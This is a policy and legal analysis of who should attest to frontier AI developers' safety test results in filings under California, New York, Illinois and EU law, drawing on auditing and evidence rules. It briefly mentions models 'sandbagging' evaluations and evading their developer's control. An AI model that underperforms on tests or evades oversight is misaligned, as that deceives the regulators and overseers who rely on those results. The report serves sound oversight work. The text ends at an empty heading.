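# Who should certify AI developers' safety evaluation results in regulatory filings

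## What is certified in a safety filing, and who could certify it?

Frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models take the most computing power to train, test those models for dangerous abilities. For some years they did this testing, and reported on it, voluntarily. Laws in California and the European Union now require parts of this work, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives lab staff a summary of the requirements. A regulatory filing is a document, such as a transparency report or an audit report, that a developer must submit to an authority or publish under such a law.

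The certifier of a test result in a filing attests to it, which means signing a statement of fact and answering, personally or professionally, for its truth. The certifier can be inside or outside the company. The choice is awkward because a company's own statements draw on inside access but come from a party with a stake in the answer, while outsiders without that stake often cannot see enough to assess the risk (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

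### Evaluations, frameworks and thresholds

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, to judge whether it could cause serious harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual distinction between capabilities and propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, such as breaking into a server. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies, such as breaking into servers without being asked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capabilities that worry researchers, including cyberattacks, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, deception, psychological manipulation and AI research itself.

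Nearly all of this testing observes a model's behaviour, because researchers cannot yet read a model's internals well enough to judge its safety from them. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called elicitation. The model may also be "sandbagging", a problem listed in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which means that it responds to an evaluation in ways that differ significantly from its performance under real conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore warns that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

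A test score means little unless the developer has said which scores matter. It does this in a safety framework, its published rules for testing models, setting risk thresholds and acting when a model crosses one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve frameworks were public. Nine contained capability thresholds, and in seven the developer said it intended to elicit the model's full capabilities during testing.

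OpenAI's framework shows how a threshold works. For cybersecurity it has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets; OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. "Critical" is a good deal worse. One way to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, and here the framework demands safeguards even while the model is still in development. (OpenAI has been rewriting the document since August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.)

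Neither level contains a percentage. Microsoft says in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is at an early stage, but xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, while AI developers typically do not.

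### From test log to filing

The first record of an evaluation is the log, which shows the instructions the model received, what it did in response and how the testers scored it. The evaluation team condenses the logs into a success rate and passes its interpretation of that rate up through the company. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

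Developers have to use judgement well before anyone drafts a legal document. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On 1 September, after more evidence and further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company now believed the model met the threshold. Both were conclusions that people drew from test results, and other people with the same results might have reached them earlier or later.

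Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its behaviour and risks. The regulatory filing is an additional document, and it may follow a different framework from the one the engineers use. For example, in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, including model reporting.

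Each retelling of a test's results is shorter than the last. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI systems rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether anybody softened or withheld a negative finding. A person who signs only the final version may never have seen any of this.

### Declaration, certification and audit

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines terms that other industries have long used for testing and certifying products, services and organisations. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. That decision follows a review of the evidence, so attestation is the last step in a sequence that starts with testing.

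What the attestation is called depends on who makes it:

- A declaration is a first-party attestation. The first party is the person or organisation that provides the product, and the standard counts investors and promoters on that side too.
- A certification is a third-party attestation. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

The second party, between these two, is someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser. The standard has no special word for a second party's attestation. It defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and it treats an outside consultant's work as a first-party activity if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

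In everyday usage, a chief executive can "certify" a report, but ISO/IEC would call the result a declaration. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency NTIA, uses the strict sense of certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. It concludes that certification requires an independent evaluation. ISO/IEC also cautions that an attestation does not by itself provide a legal guarantee, so a certifier's liability for a false statement has to come from another source, such as a statute, a contract or the rules of a profession.

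An audit differs from an evaluation, although the two overlap. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, running a hacking test on a model is an evaluation, while comparing the test's logs with what the company told the regulator is part of an audit. The auditor may also rerun the test.

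"Assurance" is the degree of confidence a certifier claims to give, and it depends on how much the certifier checked and how much they took on trust. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, prefer "review" to "audit" for a voluntary check against a company's own framework, because audits tend to be more formal and typically offer more assurance. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of whether AI developers comply with their frameworks.

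### One sentence, five statements

Take an invented filing. A developer has built a copy of a small company network, given its model some hacking tools and told it to reach a protected server. It reports to the regulator that the model completed this simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs and is therefore below the company's threshold of 50%. No real company filed this, and the numerical threshold makes the case tidier than most real ones. Anyone who signs that sentence vouches for at least five things:

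1. The runs gave this result.
2. The test was sound and the elicitation adequate.
3. The model does not cross the threshold.
4. The company followed its framework.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

The engineers who ran the test know firsthand that the count was 2 in 10. They also know what the count leaves out, such as an eleventh run that someone dropped after it crashed. Everyone after them, including whoever writes the system card, the lawyer who drafts the filing and the executive who approves it, repeats the number. An outsider can get close to firsthand knowledge by reading the logs or repeating the runs. This is also verification in ISO/IEC's sense, which covers events that have already occurred and results already obtained.

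It is harder to certify that the test was sound. The evaluation team knows which instructions it tried, which tools it supplied and how long it let the model work, but it does not know at first hand that this was enough. Deciding whether it was enough takes expert judgement about what a better attempt would have brought out. A specialist who has tested several companies' models might be better placed to make that judgement, if given proper access to the model in question. A lawyer or policy executive can only relay an expert's judgement.

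The threshold claim here looks like arithmetic, since anyone can confirm that twenty is less than fifty, leaving aside how much ten runs can show statistically. When a threshold is stated in words, someone has to decide whether success against a small simulated network amounts to automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and only the people who took part in that decision have first-hand knowledge of it. The engineers may know the score without having heard the discussion of what it meant, and the drafter of the filing may know only what was decided.

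The fourth statement concerns the company's conduct rather than the model's. It covers whether the company ran the tests when its framework said it would, had the right people review them, and put the promised security controls in place. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who implement a framework have information that nearly everyone else may lack, including senior management and the board. An executive who signs this statement is therefore probably repeating what several teams reported, and no single employee may have seen all of it. An outside reviewer would have to reconstruct the facts from sources such as organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and the codebase.

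The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable combines a forecast with a view about how much danger is tolerable, so nobody can know first-hand that it is true. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but how much is sufficient is a matter of judgement. The leaders who approved the release know first-hand that they approved it and why, and anyone else who certifies the claim is reporting their decision.

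Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether the company kept to its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company could pass the first and fail the second. Attestation, as ISO/IEC defines it, is always to a stated requirement, so if neither the law nor the framework states what level of risk is acceptable, it is unclear what the certifier would be attesting to.

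### The candidates

Six kinds of certifier could put a name to some or all of these statements.

- An advocate is a person whose job is to present the developer's case, such as a lawyer, a lobbyist or a policy executive.
- An executive is a senior officer, such as the chief executive, with authority to make decisions for the company and to speak in its name.
- An evaluation lead is the employee who directs the tests and works directly with the people who ran them.
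- A paid auditor is an outside firm that the developer selects and pays; Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies and law firms among the possible reviewers.
- A licensed auditor is a private body that the state licenses or recognises to assess AI developers, also known as an independent verification organisation (IVO).
- A government tester works for a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested models before release.

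ISO/IEC's categories do not sort these six neatly. The advocate, the executive and the evaluation lead all belong to the first party, so anything they sign on the company's behalf is a declaration. An auditor's statement is a certification only if the auditor is free of the developer's control. The definition of independence does not mention money, so it is unclear whether a fee can amount to control. The standard's examples of second parties include regulators who protect consumers and the public. On that reading, a signed statement from government testers at such a regulator would be neither a declaration nor a certification.

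## Whose signature do AI laws require today?

California, New York and Illinois regulate what frontier developers file about safety, but none requires a named person at the developer to sign the evaluation results. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models don't require this either. Under all of these laws, the company must file and faces the penalty for a false statement. From 2028, Illinois will require the signature of one individual, an outside auditor.

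| Law | Where test results appear | Who signs | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public transparency report; confidential summaries on internal use | Nobody named | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Nobody named | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus an audit report from 2028 | Nobody at the developer; the lead auditor signs the audit report | As in New York, on the developer only |
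| EU, AI Act | Technical documentation; a Model Report under the Code of Practice | Nobody named | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California: the company makes the statement

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has applied since January 2026. The other two state laws closely resemble it. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the state's law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois modelled its law on both, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

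All three states define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties concerning test results apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. The report can form part of a system card.

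"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

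The Act requires only summaries, so it does not expressly require developers to report the number of runs, the tools the model had or the effort spent on elicitation. A company could report the invented result from the previous section, 2 successes in 10 runs, as a single sentence saying that the model fell below the company's threshold. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. California's public records law does not cover these summaries, so few people outside the company will be able to check them against other evidence.

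In each of these duties, the subject of the sentence is "a large frontier developer". The company decides whether its head of evaluations, its general counsel or a policy executive writes the summary, and none of them has to put a name to it, take an oath or explain how they know it is true. In ISO/IEC's terms, the transparency report is at most a first-party declaration, and the party is a corporation. (An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a senior officer's signature, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.)

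SB 53 gives evaluation staff a way to report safety problems but does not make them signatories. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes most people who run dangerous-capability tests. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

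An engineer who thinks a published result is wrong can therefore object with some legal protection. But nobody can infer from an engineer's silence that the result is right, because the law doesn't require the engineer to confirm it.

### New York: named contacts and an online portal

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to name three contacts, but it does not make any of them answer for the truth of a filing. Developers name the contacts in a disclosure statement, which also gives the company's addresses and main owners. They must file the statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The main contact is responsible for receiving inquiries from the authorities.

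The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says large developers must confirm that they are authorised to act for the company. A person can have that authority without having seen any test logs. The same companies will send the office summaries of internal-use risk assessments, which are due 30 days after the end of each quarter under the Department's current guidance.

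New York could go further without passing another law. The office prescribes the form of the disclosure statement, and it can make rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements, if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Requiring an officer's signature on the disclosure statement would easily fall within these powers. It is less clear whether the office could require one on a transparency report, which the company publishes on its own website and can include in a system card.

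The office will at least have some technical help in reading what it receives. The governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University alongside the portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

The three states ban false statements, in almost identical words, rather than requiring a signature. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about how it implements, or whether it complies with, its own framework. The bans are broad enough to cover a false count, a misleading claim about a threshold and an untrue claim to have followed the framework, as long as the falsehood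 is material.

None of the three legislatures limited the ban to documents that a developer files or publishes under the Act. The ban therefore seems to cover a blog post, a chief executive's interview or a lobbyist's testimony, provided that the speaker is making the statement for the company. A lobbyist who tells a committee that a model poses no catastrophic risk is subject to the same rule as the colleague who writes the transparency report. In one respect this is stricter than a signature requirement, which would apply only to the signed document.

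A smaller frontier developer that misstates a catastrophic risk breaks the law, but in each state the clause that sets the main civil penalty covers only large frontier developers. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, so a customer or watchdog group that spots a false claim cannot take the developer to court under these Acts. National Law Review reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the state's ban takes effect.

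All three Acts make an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but unreasonable statement therefore does not qualify.

Suppose that, a month after release, someone gives the invented developer's model better tools and it completes the network attack in 7 of 10 runs. The company's claim that the model was below the 50% threshold was wrong. The exception probably protects the company if its testers had seriously tried to elicit the capability by the standards of the time, but probably not if a manager had cut the testing short and the company still published the claim without qualification.

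Good faith is harder to judge when people within the company know different things. If an engineer knows the team left out several runs in which the model succeeded, but the lawyer who drafts the report does not, the lawyer writes in good faith. Whether the company does too depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The statutes leave that open, and they also leave open whether the developer has to prove good faith or the attorney general has to disprove it.

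The reasonableness condition helps somewhat, since a court could find it unreasonable to publish a test result without asking the people who ran the test. But none of the Acts gives any particular person the job of asking. If the Acts required a named certifier, a court could at least start with what that person knew and had checked.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, combines most of California's duties with an outside check. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework begins a year later. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

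From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days from that point. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement applies to the firm, so the lead auditor who signs need not have that expertise personally. Bills such as California's SB 813 propose licensing or approving auditors, but Illinois does neither.

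The developer cannot hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. It can pay for the audit, but it cannot make the payment, or its size, depend on what the auditor finds. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer plainly counts, but it is unclear whether a large consulting contract does. The Act also does not stop a developer that dislikes its audit report from choosing a different auditor the next year.

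Auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their task, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to review materials on its premises and limiting notes and copies. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor could use the logs to confirm that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 test runs, but might have no right to give the model better tools and run the test again.

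The audit report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior staff to implement them and given those people real power;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts;
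- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

The assessment of internal controls is the closest any of the three states comes to checking for a responsible person inside the company, but the designated senior staff do not sign anything.

The lead auditor's signature certifies the auditor's own findings. It does not certify that the model is safe or that a particular test score is right. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the signature is a third-party attestation, assuming the auditor is independent. The requirement it refers to is one section of an Illinois statute.

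The public will see only part of the report that the lead auditor signs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, among other things, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It can also apply the redactions when officials ask for access to the report. The Act exempts any unredacted copy "in the possession of" those officials from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to hold one sometimes. However, the Act gives no procedure for obtaining it.

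### Auditing the truth of a safety claim

The Illinois audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means the whole of Section 10. That section contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. It also contains the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, together with its good-faith exception. (The rules on the auditor's own independence are in there too, so auditors have to report on whether the company was entitled to hire them.)

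An auditor who signs a clean report therefore states, among other things, that the developer has substantially complied with a ban on misleading people about catastrophic risk. Auditors who take that statement literally would need to do a great deal of work to support it.

They would first have to find the statements. A financial auditor starts from a company's accounts, but a developer's statements about catastrophic risk may be scattered across system cards, blog posts, interviews and legislative testimony, and the Act does not require the company to keep a list of them.

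The auditor would then compare each statement with the facts. For the invented filing, the auditor could verify the count from the logs. The claim that the model is below the threshold is harder to check, because a low score from a weak test can mislead people even when the count is exact. The auditor would therefore also have to judge whether the elicitation was adequate. This means the false-statement ban extends the Illinois audit somewhat beyond what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, towards assessing the quality of the tests.

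If a statement turned out to be false or misleading, the auditor would still have to decide whether it was material, a term the Act does not define, and whether the good-faith exception covered it. The auditor would need to use drafts, internal messages and perhaps interviews to find out what people at the company believed when they published the statement and what their colleagues had told them. Courts make findings like this after hearing both sides. Specialists in AI evaluation are not specifically trained to make them, and lawyers who are may be unable to judge the elicitation.

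The Act also supports a narrower reading. The report must assess internal controls and describe whether the developer "substantially complied". An auditor could check that the company has a sound procedure for reviewing risk statements before publication, test a sample of statements against the logs, and explain in the methodology that the audit covered nothing more. Auditors will probably start this way, because there is no established method for auditing claims about catastrophic risk and few firms would want to sign anything broader. Readers of the published summary may not notice how limited the audit was.

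The signature also comes late. A developer publishes its transparency report by the time it releases a model, but the audit is annual, so a model could be in use for most of a year before an auditor examines the company's claims about it.

The Act sets no penalty for an auditor whose audit is wrong. Section 25, in the text that the Illinois General Assembly enrolled, penalises a large developer for making a false statement, failing to have an audit or failing to comply with its own framework. It does not mention the auditor, and the Act creates no private right to sue. Duties under other laws still apply, so an auditor who lied could face a fraud claim. The consequences for a careless auditor would depend largely on the contract with the developer and on whether the auditor belongs to a profession that disciplines its members.

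### Federal law and the White House accord

Congress could change much of this. California's Act does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York also let their regulators designate a federal rule that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, but this option does not affect the duties on test results.

Illinois goes further by letting a developer substitute a designated federal law for the whole Act. One condition is that the federal law must require independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own. The Act describes these as audits of catastrophic risk assessments and of critical safety incident reporting. That is a little odd, because the state's own audit doesn't cover the incident-reporting duties in Section 15, and an auditor would look at incidents only as far as the developer's framework deals with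 them. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling".

The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The company heads signed personally, which the state laws do not require, but they promised to set up controls rather than vouching for test results. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

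### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states' laws. Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also keep technical documentation that includes the evaluation results and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

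Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the evaluations, their results, and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It also includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so the AI Office gets some of the raw evidence that a Californian summary can leave out.

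Signatories also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to a model already known to be safe enough or a genuine search has failed to find an evaluator. The company attaches any available reports from these evaluators to its Model Report. The reports give the AI Office another account of the model's abilities, but the evaluators vouch only for their own tests, and the company is still the one stating that the overall risk is acceptable.

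The Commission has stronger means of checking than any of the three states. It can demand documents, and it can require access to a model to evaluate it or have appointed independent experts do so. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Because negligence is enough, the standard is close to the American one, under which a false statement escapes a penalty only if it was both honest and reasonable. A false claim in an unrequested Model Report might instead count as a breach of the underlying duties to evaluate and assess, though this is less certain.

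When the Commission requests information under the AI Act, the people with legal authority to represent the provider must supply it. Their lawyers may do so on their behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A lawyer can therefore give the Commission a developer's test results without personally attesting to them.

The EU requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to draw up a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. The declaration must carry a signature and the signatory's name and function. The EU did not extend this requirement to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

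## Why does the law separate the advocate from the sworn witness?

American courts generally bar a lawyer who argues a case at trial from also testifying about its facts. Two of the reasons apply about as strongly to AI safety filings as to trials: a lawyer owes loyalty to the client, and many of a lawyer's papers are confidential. A third reason, that lawyers seldom know the facts firsthand, applies to test results but less to the conclusions a company draws from them. The best-known reason, the risk of confusing a jury, applies only in a weaker form.

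### Lawyers who testify

Nearly every state has adopted some form of the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct. Model Rule 3.7 forbids a lawyer to act as an advocate at a trial in which the lawyer is likely to be a necessary witness. Kansas has adopted the rule almost word for word, and the comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.7 Lawyer as Witness* explain it. A witness has to testify from personal knowledge, while an advocate explains and comments on other people's evidence. When one person does both, it may be unclear whether to take a statement "as proof or as an analysis of the proof".

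Suppose a state sues the developer from the invented filing, and the company's trial lawyer watched the simulated attack. If the lawyer tells the jury that the model reached the server only twice, jurors may not know whether they are hearing eyewitness testimony or an argument about the logs. This is unfair to the state if the jury believes the number mainly because it likes the lawyer.

A lawyer's testimony can also harm the client. If the lawyer remembers events differently from the client, such as by remembering an eleventh run, the two have a conflict of interest. The Oregon State Bar points out that adverse or merely equivocal testimony may damage the client's case.

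The rule has three exceptions. A lawyer may act as both advocate and witness if nobody contests the testimony, if it concerns the nature and value of the lawyer's own services in the case, or if losing the lawyer would cause the client substantial hardship. The comments justify the second exception partly because the judge has seen the lawyer's work firsthand, so the court depends less on the two sides to test the testimony.

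Rule 3.4(e), in the version Kansas Courts publish, forbids lawyers at trial to assert personal knowledge of disputed facts unless they are testifying as witnesses. This keeps a lawyer from avoiding the witness stand and testifying in a closing argument instead. Lawyers also may not give a personal opinion on whether a witness is credible. The developer's lawyer can argue that the logs show two successes, but can't add that the evaluation team are careful people who would never cut corners. A developer may make that claim in a transparency report, as long as it isn't materially false or misleading.

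### Who swears to the facts, and who signs

Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. This requirement is fairly easy to meet. The witness's own testimony can be that evidence, and according to the drafting committee's notes, a witness may testify to what he "thinks he knows from personal perception". But a witness who has only heard a fact from someone else cannot testify to the fact itself. If an engineer told the lawyer that the count was 2 in 10, the lawyer could testify that the engineer said so, subject to the hearsay rules, but not that the count was 2 in 10.

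Two exceptions matter for companies. Expert witnesses may base opinions on facts they did not observe. An opponent can also use a party's own statements against it even if the speaker had no first-hand knowledge, according to the comment to Tennessee Courts' *Rule 602*. An attorney general could therefore use a transparency report against the developer without showing that the report's author had seen the evaluation logs. A state doesn't need a knowledgeable signatory to punish a company for a false filing, but anyone relying on the filing as evidence that the model is safe has much more reason to care who signed it.

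Before a civil trial, each side can send the other written questions. Rule 33 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the answers to be in writing and under oath. The person answering signs the answers, and the lawyer signs only the objections. In *Huthnance v. District of Columbia* (2008), a federal court called this requirement "critical". Lawyers often draft the answers too, but the person who signs them is responsible for what they say.

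A corporation can't swear an oath, so Rule 33 lets any officer or agent answer for it. That person must provide the information available to the company but need not have firsthand knowledge of it. Some courts have even let a company's lawyer serve as the agent. If a safety law copied Rule 33, a named person would sign for the facts but might have only recently learned them from someone else.

Rule 33 also lets a party hand over its business records instead of answering, if the other side could find the answer in them with about the same effort. A developer could in principle give a regulator its test logs on that basis, but it would struggle to meet the condition because its engineers can read the logs far more easily than an outsider can.

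A lawyer's signature on a court paper is a weaker assurance than a witness's oath. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies that the factual claims have evidentiary support, or probably will after further investigation. This certification is only "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. Lawyers who sign a complaint about the 2-in-10 result are stating that they looked into it and found some evidence, without claiming to have seen the runs.

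The consequences differ as well. A witness who lies under oath commits perjury. Under Rule 11, a court may sanction a careless lawyer, but only as much as needed to deter a repeat. If the opponent asks for the sanction, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, suggested in 2026 that lawyers also certify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately. Any lawyer can check that personally, but most could not check a hacking test.

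The good-faith exception in the American AI laws is much closer to Rule 11 than to an oath, because it doesn't require anyone at the company to have firsthand knowledge of the facts.

### Auditors as public watchdogs

In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, began a routine audit of the oil company Amerada Hess and found questionable payments of $7,830 from a special account. It opened a criminal investigation and demanded the files of the company's independent auditor, Arthur Young. The files included the auditor's estimates of how much extra tax the company might owe. Such estimates show the "soft spots" in a tax return, where the company has taken positions that might not hold up.

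An appeals court refused to let the IRS have an auditor's papers. It reasoned that companies would be franker with their auditors if the law protected auditors' papers, much as it protects papers that lawyers prepare for litigation. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). It held that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, with a duty to present the client's case "in the most favorable possible light", whereas an auditor who certifies a company's public reports owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. The Court said this "public watchdog" function requires total independence from the client.

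If an auditor's job is incompatible with an advocate's, the auditor must not take on advocacy either. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2021) applies this in Rule 2-01, its rule on auditor independence. The Commission does not recognise auditors as independent if they are incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think so. It looks first at whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

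- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
- has auditors check their own work;
- makes the auditor act as a manager or employee of the client;
- puts the auditor in the position of an advocate for the client.

Under a later clause of Rule 2-01, on expert services, auditors lose their independence if they give an expert opinion to advance a client's interests in litigation or in a regulatory or administrative proceeding. They may still give a factual account of their work and explain their conclusions. Under a similar rule, an AI auditor could tell a regulator what it found in the logs and why it thought the elicitation was weak, but it couldn't argue on the developer's behalf that the regulator should take no action against the company.

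Illinois has no rule this specific for its AI auditors. A law firm that lobbied for a developer and then audited it would probably have to disclose the lobbying as a conflict, and the auditing standards that the state's Act refers to might rule out the audit.

### Expert witnesses

Expert witnesses are paid by one side and may testify about things they did not see, so courts have had to decide how partisan they can be. The standard English statement comes from a 1993 case about the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship that ran aground and burned. Its insurers said the owners had done this deliberately. The judge, Peter Cresswell, thought that some of the experts had misunderstood their duties and made the trial longer, so he set the duties out. (The Court of Appeal later disagreed with him about the ship but endorsed his account of the duties.)

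An expert must give the court an objective opinion and never act as an advocate. The expert must state the facts and assumptions behind the opinion, including facts that count against it, and say when a question falls outside their expertise. If there isn't enough data, they must call the opinion provisional. Anyone who certified the invented developer's elicitation on these terms would have to mention the crashed eleventh run and admit how little ten runs can establish.

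In *White Burgess* (2015), Canada's Supreme Court had to decide how independent an expert must be before a court will hear their evidence. Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors for negligence after another accounting firm, Grant Thornton, found problems in the accounts. The shareholders' expert witness was a partner at Grant Thornton. The former auditors argued that she couldn't be impartial because her own firm might be liable if its approach turned out to be wrong.

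The court admitted her report. It held that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that judges should exclude them on this ground only in very clear cases. Employment by one of the parties does not usually disqualify an expert. A direct financial interest in the outcome is more worrying, and an expert who takes on the role of an advocate fails the test. Lesser doubts about bias affect how much weight the evidence gets.

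On that reasoning, a developer's head of evaluations could testify as an expert about the company's own tests, as long as they didn't argue the company's case. Owning shares in the company might be a bigger problem than earning a salary from it, and employees of AI companies often own a lot of shares.

The Securities and Exchange Commission is much stricter than the Canadian court. Under its rule, an auditor who owns any of the client's shares is not independent. One likely reason is that an expert in court faces hostile questions and usually a rival expert, whereas an auditor's opinion goes straight to investors. A safety filing is more like an audit opinion, so the auditor's standard is probably the better model for anyone who claims to certify a filing independently.

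### Where the rules stop

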